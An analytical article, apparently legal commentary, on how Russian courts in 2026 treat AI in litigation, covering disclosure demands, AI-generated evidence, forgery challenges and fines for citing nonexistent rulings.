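Life.ru warns of fines but cites no article of law as their basis. Article 119 of the Arbitrazh Procedure Code allows courts to impose fines only on grounds that the code provides for, such as disrespect for the court. According to Российская газета, the Vologda court fined StroyAktiv on this ground for its citations, not for failing to disclose its use of AI.

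A deliberately false AI disclosure could fall under the same heading, since it is also a knowing falsehood addressed to the judge. An invented citation can lead to a fine whether or not AI use was disclosed. Neither consequence depends on whether the Samara demand is valid.

An order to pay costs is another consequence with a sound legal basis. Under Article 111, the court can order a party to pay all the costs of the case if the party abused its rights or failed in its procedural duties, and this disrupted a hearing, delayed the proceedings or obstructed a lawful decision. If the court postpones a hearing for a month because nobody can find three rulings cited in the defendant's response, the defendant may have to pay the costs of that delay even if it wins. Civil courts have similar powers under paragraph 20 of ruling No. 15. They can charge costs to a participant who obstructed preparation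 of the case, and if a party systematically resists timely preparation, they can award the other side compensation for lost time.

If a party ignores questions about the origin of its evidence, the most likely consequence is that the judge will not believe the evidence. Under Article 9 of the Arbitrazh Procedure Code, participants bear the risk of their own failure to act. For example, if a claimant submits an AI-generated damage estimate and does not answer questions about where it came from, the judge may give it little weight and award less money, without needing a special rule on AI.

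It is much harder to justify a penalty for silence alone, when the filing is accurate. The possibilities look like this:

- The court could refuse to proceed with the claim. Under Article 128 it can pause a claim that lacks something required by Articles 125 and 126, but an AI disclosure is not among the requirements.
- The court could fine the party for withholding evidence. Article 66 allows this when somebody fails to hand over evidence that the court has formally requested. A statement about drafting that nobody has yet written is not really evidence in that person's possession.
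- The court could fine the party for failing to comply with its order. Article 332 provides for fines for not carrying out court rulings, but it belongs to the part of the code on enforcement, and using it against a party that ignored an invitation would be a stretch.
- The court could reject the legal argument. It can do so if the argument is wrong, but it has to apply the correct law even if a chatbot was the first to mention it.

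A party also has no easy way to challenge the demand before the final decision. Under Article 188, participants can appeal an order separately only if the code provides for such an appeal or the order prevents the case from moving forward. An AI paragraph meets neither condition. Paragraph 67 of ruling No. 15 applies the same approach to preparation orders in civil cases. The party can raise its objection when it appeals the final decision, but the AI paragraph will matter to the higher court only if it affected the result.

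### The Supreme Court's review

On 27 May 2026, six days after the Plenum adopted ruling No. 15, the Supreme Court announced a nationwide study of how courts deal with AI. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Supreme Court to Launch First Comprehensive Review of AI Legal Cases* (2026) reports that the study covers all types of legal proceedings, which should include arbitrazh cases. The Court plans to then issue formal clarifications for lower courts, but it gave no completion date.

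Much of the review concerns other matters, such as compensation for harm caused by AI, the training of models on copyrighted works, and crimes that involve deepfakes or chatbots. *The Supreme Court will compile a summary of case law*, by the law firm KKMP, gives a longer list. It includes two subjects closer to the Samara demand: whether courts accept AI-generated documents and expert opinions, and appeals on the ground that a judge used AI to reach a decision. The list does not include a party's duty to report its own use of AI.

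That is understandable, because the Court chose these subjects five months before the Samara practice began. The review could still settle how both branches of the courts treat AI evidence, which would close the first gap between paragraph 42 and the Samara demand. Judging by the published list of subjects, it is less likely to cover AI-generated legal argument.

Dmitry Efimov, deputy head of the Supreme Court's department for analysing judicial practice, described the review on 19 June to a section of an advisory council at the upper house of parliament. Existing practice is fragmentary, according to *В Верховном суде рассказали о делах, где использовался ИИ* (2026) in the parliamentary newspaper Парламентская газета. Efimov said the review would establish how many cases there had been and what they concerned, and would identify legal conflicts that need resolving. He gave the example of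 a criminal case in which a person accused of distributing drugs denied belonging to an organised group, arguing that AI could have replaced its other members. The disagreement over AI disclosures is a smaller problem, but a difference between the two procedural codes is the kind of conflict the review ought to find.

Efimov gave no date for the results in his reported remarks, and it is unclear whether the Court had produced any by early December. The other major document of the year is a Concept for introducing AI into Russian court proceedings, which the chief justice, Igor Krasnov, approved in September in order No. 59-P. Garant.ru describes it as a general document on the use of AI in the courts' own work, with goals, principles and areas of application. It is therefore a weak basis for imposing a duty on a company that files a claim.

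An amendment to the Arbitrazh Procedure Code would give the clearest answer. Solovykh argues that current law does not fully deal with digital violations in arbitrazh cases and wants binding rules in the code, although the article mainly concerns technical failures and errors by algorithms. Parliament could add AI disclosure to the required contents of a claim and a response, and specify what happens if a party omits it. A Plenum ruling on the code could help by explaining how far the judge's existing powers extend. The ruling would still have to be based on a duty in the statute, and such a duty is easier to find for evidence than for the prose of a filing.

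A test case might arrive sooner, because an order imposing a court fine, unlike a preparation order, can be appealed separately. If a judge in Samara fined a party solely for refusing to describe its use of AI, the party could appeal to the Eleventh Arbitrazh Court of Appeal, which would have to decide whether the code requires such a description.

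## Facts and evidence obtained with AI

Judges find the law themselves but mostly depend on the parties to prove the facts. A valuation or photograph made with AI can therefore decide a case, and the court has to test it before relying on it.

Paragraph 42 of ruling No. 15, which also contains the duty to report AI, lists the tests for evidence in civil cases. For relevance, the Plenum asks whether the fact matters to the case and whether the item of evidence can confirm or refute it. Admissibility means that where the law requires a particular kind of evidence, the court cannot accept another kind. For instance, a court needs a forensic psychiatric examination to declare someone legally incapable, and a chatbot's reading of the medical records cannot replace it, even if the reading is accurate. Reliability concerns whether the information is true, and sufficiency concerns whether all the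 evidence together is enough.

The Arbitrazh Procedure Code has the same four tests but allows more kinds of evidence. The Civil Procedure Code's list of permitted kinds is closed, while Article 64 of the arbitrazh code ends its list with "other documents and materials". An unusual item should therefore be easier to get into the file in Samara's arbitrazh court than in a district court, although the judge may still give it no weight.

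### A chatbot's answer as evidence

In a Moscow court, a woman claimed half the value of a KIA Sportage that had stayed with her former husband, relying on an AI service's valuation of 1.2 million roubles. The court rejected this figure because the generated answer did not take the car's condition, mileage or trim level into account, according to РИА Новости's *Суд в Москве отказался учитывать оценку стоимости автомобиля, сделанную ИИ* (2026). It instead used a professional appraiser's figure of 812,000 roubles and ordered the former husband to pay 406,000.

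The court reportedly objected to the answer's reliability. The answer was clearly relevant, since the couple disagreed about the price, and the court does not seem to have objected to AI as such. It is therefore unclear what the court would have done with a better answer. If the service had been given the mileage and condition and had listed ten similar cars for sale, the judge could have looked at the advertisements, but they would then have been the main evidence of the price.

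Two courts in Sverdlovsk Region were stricter in the case of a man accused of selling drugs. His lawyer used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to prepare an "analytical conclusion". The trial court refused to add it to the file or examine it, and the appeal court upheld the refusal. The stated reason was that conclusions drawn up with AI are not evidence under Article 74 of the Criminal Procedure Code, according to РИА Новости's *Суд не принял заключения DeepSeek по делу о наркотиках* (2026).

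That reason is sweeping. Article 74's list of permitted kinds of evidence includes "other documents", so it would have helped if the courts had explained why a printout is not one. They could have refused on the simpler ground that a chatbot's analysis of a client's case is an argument, which the lawyer can make in court without attaching the printout. The Sverdlovsk position also rests on a code that does not govern civil or arbitrazh cases.

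РИА Новости published the two reports in November and August 2026 respectively, without naming the courts or dating the rulings. A few searches found no Russian ruling from 2025 or 2026 that accepted a chatbot's answer. That is weak evidence that none exists, because a court that accepts a document nobody disputes is unlikely to make the news.

On 8 July 2025, the commercial chamber of Ukraine's Supreme Court held that an appeal court had lawfully refused to examine chatbot answers as evidence (case No. 925/496/24), according to the Ukrainian Judiciary's *Answers of artificial intelligence are not recognised as a source of reliable...* (2025). A city council had sued a company to amend a land lease and recalculate the rent, and the lower courts amended the lease. The company had asked the appeal court to examine answers from Grok and ChatGPT as electronic evidence of the literal meaning of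 clause 23(6).

The chamber reasoned that AI may assist courts but judges make the decisions, and that the company was using AI to dispute conclusions a court had already reached. It also held that AI answers are not a source of reliable, scientifically proven information.

The first reason is the stronger one in this case. The meaning of a lease clause is largely a question for the judge, so the printouts did not establish any fact. In a Russian civil case, they would probably fail the relevance test before the court considered Grok's reliability. The agreement between the two chatbots also adds little, since their training data overlaps heavily and the same person wrote the questions.

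The Ukrainian ruling's second reason is broader than necessary. Courts accept plenty of evidence that has not been scientifically proven, such as a neighbour's memory of when a lorry arrived. Requiring scientific proof makes sense if a party offers the chatbot in place of an expert, as the former wife in Moscow more or less did. The Moscow court reached a similar result by pointing to three missing details, which gives future litigants a better idea of what to supply. The Ukrainian ruling does not bind Russian courts, but it contains the clearest reasoning so far from a supreme court in the region on this kind of evidence.

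A printout is good evidence in one situation, when someone needs to prove what a chatbot's answer was. For example, if a bank's chatbot promises a customer a fee waiver and the bank later denies it, a dated copy of the conversation proves what the answer was, whether or not it was correct.

In other cases, an AI disclosure mainly helps the judge decide what to ask. The former wife in Moscow attributed her figure to AI, so the court could consider what the service had left out. If she had called it "the market value", her former husband would have had to guess where it came from. A useful disclosure would include the question put to the AI as well as its answer, because the price of a "well-kept Sportage" may differ from that of the car in the case.

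### Calculations and summaries of real records

AI output is much easier to defend when it is based on genuine records. Suppose a wholesaler claims that a carrier lost some of its goods over two years, and a chatbot reads all 1,200 of the wholesaler's delivery notes and produces a table of missing boxes.

The notes are written evidence. The table the chatbot made from them is closer to the wholesaler's own explanation of that evidence, so there is little doubt that the court can consider it. The table is relevant if the notes are. Its reliability depends on whether the chatbot read the notes correctly, and its sufficiency depends on whether the notes are in the file, because without them the judge would have to trust the software.

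A spot check can easily miss errors here. If the chatbot misreads one note in 200, the table contains about six errors, and a clerk who checks 60 notes at random has only about a 26% chance of finding any. It would be better to compare the total with a figure from another source, such as the warehouse's annual stock count, and then check every note that accounts for a large loss.

The carrier has a reason to recalculate the total itself. Under Article 70 of the Arbitrazh Procedure Code, the court can treat a circumstance as admitted if the other side does not dispute it, so a wrong total may go straight into the judgment. Disclosing that a chatbot compiled the table alerts the carrier to possible errors. According to Life.ru, the Samara court requests an explanation of the checks performed, which would help the carrier more.

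A summary can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is true. A chatbot that reduces a long correspondence to one page may leave out the email in which the wholesaler agreed to late delivery. Comparing the page with the emails it cites would not reveal the omission, so the other side has to read the correspondence, or at least search it for what is missing.

### Expert reports drafted with AI

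A court can appoint an expert when a question requires specialist knowledge, such as why a wall cracked. In civil cases, the judge may do this without a request, after raising it with the participants, as the Plenum explains in paragraph 49. The expert is personally responsible for the report and faces criminal liability for a knowingly false opinion.

The admissibility of an expert opinion can depend on which part of the work AI did. If an engineer inspects a damaged wall, takes measurements and has a chatbot tidy the description, the result is still an expert opinion. But an engineer who just uploads photographs and signs whatever cause the chatbot suggests has not really carried out the examination. The opinion is equally relevant in both cases, but its admissibility is doubtful in the second because the court appointed the engineer for their own knowledge.

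The Civil Procedure Code forbids experts to disclose what they learn during an examination, and pasting the case file into a public chatbot may well disclose it. An expert could avoid this by running a model on their own computer.

Article 86 of the arbitrazh code already provides some of the disclosure needed to judge reliability, because it requires an expert's report to state the methods used. That includes a model used to classify the cracks, but not one used to correct the grammar. The parties can also ask the court to call the expert for questioning, where an expert who only signed the report will struggle to explain why the crack widens towards the top. If doubts remain, the court can order a second examination by another expert.

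Courts treat a report that a party buys before suing as an ordinary document, because they did not appoint its author. In a civil case, the party that submits the report has to disclose any facts in it that came from AI. The party may not know that the author used a chatbot, so it would be sensible to ask before filing.

### Altered and generated images

AI can do more damage with images than with any other kind of evidence, because people tend to treat a photograph as a record of what happened. Edited photographs range widely between genuine and fake. Cropping changes nothing inside the frame, but sharpening software based on a generative model may add detail that the camera never captured. If it turns a grey smudge on a number plate into a clear "8", it has generated a likely digit, much as a chatbot does when it produces a case number.

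Using a generated image can be proper. For example, a restaurant owner might use one to show how an unfinished dining room was supposed to look. This helps the judge follow the argument, as long as nobody mistakes the image for a photograph of the room.

Both codes accept audio and video recordings, so admissibility is rarely a problem. A photograph of damaged goods is relevant if it shows the goods in dispute, and reliable if it shows them as they were. The best proof of both is usually the original file on the original phone, along with a witness who was there. An image with no original, no known photographer and no supporting evidence is unlikely to be sufficient.

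Article 77 of the Civil Procedure Code already requires something close to disclosure for recordings. A party that submits one must state when, by whom and in what conditions it was made, and a truthful answer would reveal that a recording was generated with AI. If AI was used to enhance a recording, the party should also state what the software changed and file the unedited version, so that the judge can check whether a detail was in the original.

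A party that sets out to deceive the court will not disclose anything, of course. The other side then has to challenge the evidence.

### Challenging evidence as forged

Evgeny Masharov, deputy head of a commission of Russia's Civic Chamber, a state advisory body, told the news agency TASS in November 2026 that when one side submits documents created with neural networks, the other has the right to claim that they are forged. The court then warns the opponent about criminal liability, he said, and may order an expert examination or ask for more material. Parties often withdraw the disputed documents voluntarily, according to RT's *Эксперт напомнил о праве оспорить в суде созданные нейросетью доказательства* (2026).

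Masharov's account fits the arbitrazh code better than the civil one. *Falsification of evidence as a form of manifestation of lies* summarises Article 186 of the Civil Procedure Code as saying that the court may commission an expert examination or propose that the parties submit other evidence. Article 161 of the Arbitrazh Procedure Code sets out a fuller procedure.

| Step | Civil code, Article 186 | Arbitrazh code, Article 161 |
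|---|---|---|
| Making the allegation | No special form | In writing |
| Criminal liability | No warning in the article | The judge explains the consequences |
| Voluntary withdrawal | Not in the article | The judge removes the item if the party that filed it agrees |
| Checking the allegation | The judge may do so | The judge must do so if that party refuses to withdraw the item |

Under Article 186 of the Civil Procedure Code, a court may investigate a claim that evidence is forged but does not have to. Anastasia Strazheva (2021), in *Проблема судебного усмотрения при заявлении стороны о подложности доказательства*, treats this discretion as an obstacle to justice and proposes making investigation a duty through legislation or a Plenum ruling. The Plenum did not mention Article 186 in the part of ruling No. 15 on evidence, so a civil judge who is told that a photograph is fake can still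 choose whether to investigate.

Masharov's remark about the right to claim forgery also needs qualifying, because a document is not forged merely by being produced with AI. Arbitrazh law does not define falsified evidence, so the law firm Zuykov's *Allegation on Falsification of Evidence During Arbitration* uses the ordinary meaning, a deliberate act intended to deceive. The Supreme Court's 2021 guidance on arbitrazh trials further limits the falsification procedure to documents that somebody fabricated for the court or altered, for example by backdating them. If a party claims that a genuine document contains untrue information, the court considers the claim in its ordinary assessment of the evidence.

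A forgery challenge would therefore have been a poor way to contest the Moscow car valuation. The valuation was unreliable, but a real service had produced it and the former wife had attributed it to AI. Her former husband needed a better valuation, which the court had.

An allegation of fabrication is much better suited to a fake photograph. Suppose a buyer refuses to pay for floor tiles and files a photograph of smashed boxes. The supplier notices that the boxes carry a logo it stopped using two years before the delivery, and alleges in writing that the photograph is fabricated. The judge explains the criminal consequences, which the supplier can also face if it knows the accusation is false, and then asks whether the buyer will withdraw the photograph.

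If the buyer agrees to withdraw the picture, the court decides the case on the remaining evidence. This is quick, which probably explains why withdrawals are common, but the court may never find out who made the picture. If the buyer refuses, the judge has to check the picture and could ask for the phone and the original file, obtain the carrier's own photographs from the day of delivery, or order an expert examination. In arbitrazh cases, a judge usually needs a party's request or consent to order an expert examination, but needs neither when checking an allegation of forgery.

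A judge does not always need an expert examination. If the carrier's photographs show intact boxes and the buyer signed for them without comment, the judge can reject the picture without determining which software made it. Under the 2021 guidance, the judge can also decline to examine an allegation if the disputed item could not affect the outcome.

Falsifying evidence is a crime under Article 303 of the Criminal Code. A notice on the municipal website of Starodub, a town in Bryansk Region, describes the offence as a conscious distortion of the facts to be proved, for example through artificially created items or documents that contain no reliable information. An AI-generated picture of damage that never happened fits this description. A manager who files such a picture from an employee, believing it is real, has not consciously distorted anything, but the picture is still worthless as evidence.

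Disclosure helps honest parties most here. A buyer who writes "we used AI to brighten this photograph, and the original is attached" can hardly have meant to deceive the court about the brightening. It is harder to show good faith after admitting the edit only later, even if the boxes really were broken.

Falsified evidence can also be a ground for reopening a decided case on newly discovered facts, as Timofeev and Popov discuss in *Evidence Falsification as a Ground for Court Decision Review*. Both codes require that a criminal court has first established the falsification in a final verdict and that the fake led to an unlawful or unfounded decision. A supplier who begins to suspect the picture of broken tiles only after losing the case would therefore have to persuade investigators to pursue a criminal case over it.

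## Fines for invented court decisions

Russian courts began fining parties for invented citations about three months before the Samara court started asking about AI. All known fines from 2026 come from arbitrazh courts. The earliest with a known date is from July, two months after the Supreme Court's guidance on preparing civil cases.

### A defendant's appeal in Western Siberia

The Arbitrazh Court of the West Siberian District reviews decisions from Novosibirsk, Omsk, Tomsk and several other regions. In July it fined a company 50,000 roubles because the company's lawyers had cited non-existent rulings, according to Аргументы недели's *Судья попросил не тыкать ему искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

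The company was the defendant, and the citations were in its cassation appeal. This is normally the second appeal in a Russian case, and the court that hears it checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but generally does not review their findings of fact. Прайм's *Суды начали штрафовать за использование ИИ при составлении исков* (2026) reports that the rulings were missing from open databases and that the appeal also contained made-up quotations. The court treated this as disrespect. Neither outlet names the company or gives its explanation.

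Invented citations turn up in cassation appeals probably because the party has usually lost twice and can no longer argue much about the facts, so it badly needs a higher court's ruling that supports its position. But citing a ruling that does not exist is risky there, because the judges work with case law constantly and know their own district's decisions well.

### The coffee shop in Votkinsk

The best-documented case involves Alexander Antropov, an entrepreneur from Votkinsk in the Udmurt Republic, who opened a coffee shop under a chain's brand. The brand's owners sued after mystery shoppers they had sent found that the shop broke the chain's standards. The first two courts ordered Antropov to pay 19,000 roubles.

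Antropov appealed to the Intellectual Property Court, a specialised arbitrazh court that hears cassation appeals in disputes over trademarks, patents and similar rights. The appeal contained 12 citations of case law. According to Прайм's *Суд оштрафовал бизнесмена за фейковую судебную практику, сгенерированную ИИ* (2026), the court's press office said in August that the court had found that some of them referred to nonexistent rulings or attributed conclusions to courts that had not reached them. One of these was a supposed legal position of the Supreme Court. The press office did not say how many of the 12 were false.

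Antropov's representative, a lawyer, told the court that AI services were to blame for the inaccuracies and that the inaccuracies did not show disrespect. The lawyer called any misquotation a technical error by whoever had compiled the document and said the false citations were isolated. Аргументы недели reports that Antropov cited a lack of legal training as the reason for using an AI service and for being unable to judge whether the citations were correct.

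Neither defence is very convincing. A technical error might explain a wrong digit in a real case number, but not a ruling that nobody can find under any number. Legal training helps a reader judge whether a ruling is relevant, but anyone can check whether it is in the free online register by typing in the case number. The lawyer's claim that the errors were isolated is also a little odd, because the appeal had only 12 citations, one of them to the country's highest court.

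The court rejected both defences and fined Antropov 5,000 roubles, about a quarter of the sum in dispute. It reasoned that a participant acting in good faith should not even consider misrepresenting the facts to a court, and that doing otherwise shows clear disregard for the rules of conduct.

### The Supreme Court's advice to lawyers

On 9 September, less than two weeks after the reports about Antropov, Vedomosti reported that the Supreme Court had advised checking documents after using AI. The Court was responding to a representative who had cited an AI-generated "clarification".

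The wording suggests that this was not Antropov's case, although the timing and the supposed Supreme Court position in his appeal fit. Russian lawyers normally use "clarification" (*razyasnenie*) for general guidance, such as a Plenum ruling, whereas Antropov's appeal attributed a position to a Supreme Court decision in a particular dispute. It is unclear who the representative was and whether the court imposed a fine.

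Inventing general guidance from the Plenum is arguably worse than inventing a judgment, since lower courts have to follow that guidance in every similar case. It should also be easier to catch, because the Plenum numbers its rulings by year and had only reached No. 15 by late May 2026, so a judge can quickly check the whole year's list.

There is no penalty for ignoring the recommendation. Vedomosti's headline also addresses it to advocates, and many people who appear in arbitrazh courts, including in-house lawyers, company directors and entrepreneurs like Antropov, are not members of the bar. They would still do well to follow it. After such public advice, people who appear in court professionally can't easily claim to be surprised when a chatbot invents a ruling.

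This advice is separate from the same month's Concept on the courts' own use of AI, but consistent with it. According to Российская газета, the Concept recognises that a neural network may invent laws or court decisions, requires judges to confirm the results of AI's work, and forbids the use of public neural networks to process case materials. The Supreme Court expects more than 95% of judges to use AI services by 2030 and algorithms to draft 30% to 50% of procedural documents. A judge who signed a draft containing an invented ruling would make the same mistake as Antropov, with more serious results.

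### StroyAktiv in Vologda

The courts' press service made StroyAktiv's fine of 30,000 roubles public on 5 October. It is the only known case from a court of first instance, and the only one in which a claimant is known to have been at fault.

All four missing rulings in the amended claim were attributed to the Arbitrazh Court of the North-Western District, which reviews decisions from Vologda. Apart from Supreme Court rulings, that court's rulings would have been the most useful to cite. A Vologda judge was also most likely to look them up, because a judge wants to know what the reviewing court thinks before deciding against it.

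StroyAktiv said it had copied the rulings from the internet and admitted that they had nothing to do with its case. It may have been trying to show that the citations did no harm, but if they were irrelevant, it is unclear why the company put them in the claim. The court fined the company for disrespect.

### Three reports of a 50,000-rouble fine

Российская газета also mentions, in its report on StroyAktiv, that an arbitrazh court had earlier fined a firm called TsSS 50,000 roubles over a cassation appeal. The appeal cited a ruling by the Presidium of the former Supreme Arbitrazh Court and one by the Supreme Court. A check showed that some of the decisions did not exist and that the firm had misquoted others. The court called this knowingly providing false information and "falsification of sources", and accused the firm of trying to influence it with the non-existent authority of a top court.

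On 2 November, RuNews24.ru's *Нейросеть подставила* (2026) reported that a Novosibirsk company had paid a 50,000-rouble fine after having AI write an appeal. The same day, Сиб.фм's *Новосибирцев за использование ИИ в суде могут оштрафовать на 50 000 рублей* (2026) warned local readers about fines of that size.

The Novosibirsk company is probably the defendant in the West Siberian case, though neither of the November articles clearly identifies the case. The sum and the type of document match, and cassation appeals from Novosibirsk normally go to the West Siberian District court. Both articles also present the fines as a national trend, so they do not appear to be reporting a new ruling.

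It is harder to tell which court fined TsSS. Its fine resembles the West Siberian one in almost every reported detail. Both were for 50,000 roubles, date from before October, and involved a cassation appeal with missing rulings and false quotations. But Российская газета then quotes a ruling by the North-Western District court that using AI to prepare an appeal is no excuse. StroyAktiv had filed an amended claim in Vologda, not an appeal, so the quotation fits TsSS much better. If it comes from the TsSS case, TsSS and the West Siberian defendant are different companies.

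Two courts probably each fined a company 50,000 roubles, but the newspaper could have made a mistake. StroyAktiv's missing rulings also carried the name of the North-Western District court, so a journalist could easily have attached that name to the wrong quotation. The TsSS ruling would settle this, and the register of arbitrazh cases allows searches by party name, although several firms may share such a short abbreviation.

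On that reading there are four known fines:

| Court | Party and document | What was false | Reported explanation | Fine (roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Siberian District, July | Unnamed defendant, cassation appeal | Missing rulings, invented quotations | None reported | 50,000 |
| Intellectual Property Court, August | Antropov, cassation appeal | Some of 12 citations | AI errors, no legal training | 5,000 |
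| Probably North-Western District, before 5 October | TsSS, cassation appeal | Missing and misquoted top-court rulings | Use of AI | 50,000 |
| Vologda Region, reported 5 October | StroyAktiv, amended claim | Four missing rulings | Copied from the internet | 30,000 |

The fines in these four cases add up to 135,000 roubles, or about $1,700 at the rate in early November. Коммерсантъ's *Прецедент или галлюцинация* (2026) put the worldwide total of such fines above $1.6 million by July. The true Russian figure may well be higher, because the cases became known through press offices, journalists and lawyers, and a judge can fine a company without anyone reporting it.

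### Who admitted using AI

The news coverage presents all of these as AI cases, but the evidence for that varies a lot.

The evidence is strongest for Antropov, whose representative told the court about the AI services, as the court's press office confirmed. Российская газета reports that TsSS said it had prepared the text with AI. The quoted ruling supports this if it comes from the same case, because a court is unlikely to reject an excuse that nobody offered.

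The newspaper says the same about StroyAktiv, which is hard to reconcile with the company's account of copying from the internet. Both could be true if the company used a chatbot for the text and a website for the case law, or if it told the court different things at different times. But the passage the newspaper quotes from the courts' press service does not mention AI. The safest conclusion is that StroyAktiv admitted copying and that its use of AI is unproven.

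Nobody reports that the West Siberian defendant admitted using a neural network. Аргументы недели states as fact that one generated the rulings, while Прайм says more cautiously that lawyers link such cases to the spread of neural networks. The lawyers are probably right, because people rarely bother to invent rulings with dates and plausible quotations, and language models do it easily. But people miscopied and misquoted rulings long before chatbots, so the fact that a ruling cannot be found does not by itself show that a neural network generated it.

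This uncertainty did not affect the fines. A court that cannot find a cited ruling can ask the party to produce it. If the party can't, the court does not need to know whether a program wrote the citation, or which one.

### The rule on court fines

Under Article 119 of the Arbitrazh Procedure Code, a court can fine a participant in the case, or somebody else in the courtroom, for disrespect. The fine goes to the federal budget, so an opponent who spent time looking for an invented ruling has to ask for costs separately.

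Since amendments in 2018, Article 119 has capped fines at 5,000 roubles for an individual, 30,000 for an official and 100,000 for an organisation. Российская газета reports that the limit for a party's representative is also 5,000 roubles.

Antropov's fine was the smallest of the four, but it was apparently the maximum, because an individual entrepreneur is legally a person and not an organisation. The West Siberian defendant and TsSS each paid half the maximum for an organisation, and StroyAktiv paid less than a third. Relative to these ceilings, the Intellectual Property Court was therefore no more lenient than the other courts, even in a case worth 19,000 roubles.

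The ceilings also help explain why the courts fined the companies and not the people who wrote the documents. Российская газета gives two reasons. Procedural rights belong to the participant in the case, so the participant answers for how its representative uses them. A fine of 5,000 roubles is also no serious threat to a representative, whereas a company will notice a fine of 30,000 or 50,000.

The first reason is legally stronger. The second is true, but it unfortunately means that a client who never saw a draft and has never used a chatbot has to pay the fine for their lawyer's invented ruling. The client may be able to recover the money from the lawyer as a loss under their contract, but that means another dispute, and few companies will start one over 50,000 roubles. The lawyer is more likely to lose the client than to repay the fine.

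If the person facing a fine is not at the hearing, the court schedules a separate hearing on the fine and notifies them, so that they can explain what happened. An implausible explanation can make their position worse. The courts presumably heard about technical errors and unnamed websites at such hearings.

Courts of general jurisdiction can also fine people for disrespect, under the Civil Procedure Code, but none of the known fines comes from one. Litigants there probably invent at least as many rulings, since more of them are individuals without lawyers. The difference may be that an arbitrazh judge can look up almost any arbitrazh ruling in a single register within seconds.

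### Can carelessness be disrespect?

The courts have some support for applying the word "disrespect" to documents, although an unchecked citation looks more like sloppiness. In 2017 the Plenum of the Supreme Court issued guidance on procedural fines in administrative cases. It describes disrespect as clear disregard for the court's rules of conduct and gives indecent language in a filing as an example. The Intellectual Property Court used very similar words about Antropov.

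It is less clear whether this applies to accidental false citations. The Vologda court warned about *deliberate* false citations, and the court in the TsSS case referred to *knowingly* false information. People who paste in a chatbot's citation usually believe, or at least hope, that it is right, so the courts' wording, taken literally, would not cover them.

A court can still infer from the circumstances that a party knew a ruling was invented. TsSS attributed a ruling to the Presidium of a court that parliament abolished in 2014. The Presidium has issued no rulings since then, so lawyers have had more than a decade to read the existing ones, and a professional who cites one that nobody else has heard of should at least suspect a problem. The inference is much weaker against an entrepreneur who runs a coffee shop.

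The other way is to treat indifference as the offence. A party that cites a ruling is telling the judge that the ruling exists and that it has some basis for saying so. If the party never checked, the second claim is false whatever the chatbot wrote, and the party knows it didn't check. The Intellectual Property Court's reasoning about good faith comes close to this, and it explains Antropov's fine better than an accusation of lying would.

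This second approach better reflects what usually happens, but it needs a limit. Lawyers sometimes mistype case numbers. If the real ruling is easy to find and supports the argument, the mistake takes the judge two minutes to sort out and nobody should be fined for it. Antropov's representative appealed to this kind of mistake by calling the misquotations technical errors. The defence failed because some of the citations did not correspond to any real ruling.

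The harsher phrase in the TsSS case, "falsification of sources", does not refer to the crime of falsifying evidence, because a ruling cited as legal authority is not evidence. A party could be prosecuted for that crime if it forged a copy of a court decision and filed it to prove a fact, such as its opponent's loss in an earlier lawsuit.

### False citations, AI use and silence

Several headlines about these cases are misleading. Сиб.фм's says that Novosibirsk residents may face fines of 50,000 roubles for using AI in court, and Прайм's says that courts have begun to fine people for using AI to draft claims. The articles' first sentences are more accurate, as Сиб.фм writes of *careless* use of neural networks and Прайм writes of references to nonexistent court decisions and laws. The sum in Сиб.фм's headline is also wrong for most of its readers, because an arbitrazh court cannot fine an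 individual more than 5,000 roubles.

In all four cases the court punished false content. No court is reported to have objected to a correct citation because a chatbot found it, or to have fined a party for accurate text written by AI. TsSS blamed the software, but that did not help it. Российская газета quotes a ruling in which the court says that whoever files a document is responsible for the accuracy of the generated text. In the newspaper's summary, the person who signed and sent the document answers for it whether a lawyer, a trainee or a neural network wrote it.

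None of the reports, the latest of which is from 7 December, mentions a fine for failing to disclose the use of AI. This is unsurprising because the four parties filed their documents in other courts before the Samara practice became public, and no clear rule required them to disclose anything. The Plenum's sentence on disclosure did not apply to Antropov, both because his case was in an arbitrazh court and because the false citations concerned the law, not facts. Звезда's *Россиянина оштрафовали на пять тысяч рублей за выдуманные ИИ решения судов* (2026) nonetheless ends its account of his fine by saying that the Plenum has obliged participants to disclose AI use in preparing procedural documents. Аргументы недели says much the same but limits the duty to civil proceedings.

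A company that used a chatbot without disclosing it but checked every citation has done nothing that any of these courts punished. Copying four rulings from a website without opening them would put a company in StroyAktiv's position even if it had never used a chatbot.

### Whether disclosure would have protected these parties

Disclosing AI use in the original filing probably would not have prevented the fines, although none of the fined parties is reported to have tried it. Antropov and TsSS blamed AI only when they had to explain their citations. A judge may see that as an excuse, whereas earlier disclosure would have warned the court. The cases therefore give only indirect evidence of its effect.

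If Antropov's appeal had said that an AI service selected the case law, his later explanation would have been more credible, but the rulings would still have been nonexistent. The Intellectual Property Court seems to have accepted that he used AI and had no legal training, and it still fined him what appears to be the maximum. TsSS would still have faced the objection that filers are responsible for generated text, which applies just as strongly when they disclose it in advance. StroyAktiv may have had no AI use to disclose.

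A note admitting that the party has not checked a citation has a better chance of avoiding a fine, because the accusations of knowing falsehood made in the Vologda and TsSS cases would not apply. The judge could still find it disrespectful to receive a list of unverified citations and, in effect, be asked to check them.

Checking the citations would have protected all four. StroyAktiv could have searched the register for its four rulings in a few minutes, and Antropov could have looked up all 12 of his in an evening. Прайм quotes the lawyer Yana Kirillova, who blames people for using AI in place of real lawyers. That does not explain these cases very well, though it may often be true of others. According to Аргументы недели, the West Siberian defendant's false citations came from its lawyers. Kirillova is more convincing when she warns that claimants are not safe just because a court has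 accepted their AI-written claim. When accepting a claim, a judge mostly checks formalities: whether it names the parties, states the demands and includes the required attachments. The judge may not look up the citations until weeks later, by which time the other side has probably read them too.

None of the four is reported to have withdrawn a false citation in those weeks, before the court started asking questions, so there is no Russian example of how a judge would respond. But a party that corrects its own mistake plainly shows some respect for the court, and a judge would find it much harder to fine that party for disrespect.

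## Whether a disclosure can be checked and whether it helps

A party that answers the Samara court in full tells the judge that its citations are sound, which passages a chatbot wrote, and how someone checked the result. The judge can test the citations in minutes, but nobody can reliably tell whether a chatbot wrote a given paragraph, and the judge mostly has to take the party's word about the checks.

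### Looking up the citations

Even without an AI disclosure, a judge can look up a ruling in the register of arbitrazh cases, as the courts that imposed fines in 2026 apparently did.

A disclosure can still save time by showing the judge where to look. Suppose a response cites 12 rulings, two of them invented, and the judge has time to open three. If the judge picks three at random, the chance of finding at least one invented ruling is about 45%. If the defendant has truthfully identified three citations as supplied by a chatbot, and the two invented ones are among them, the judge will find both by opening those three. An inaccurate disclosure wastes time by directing the judge to the wrong paragraphs.

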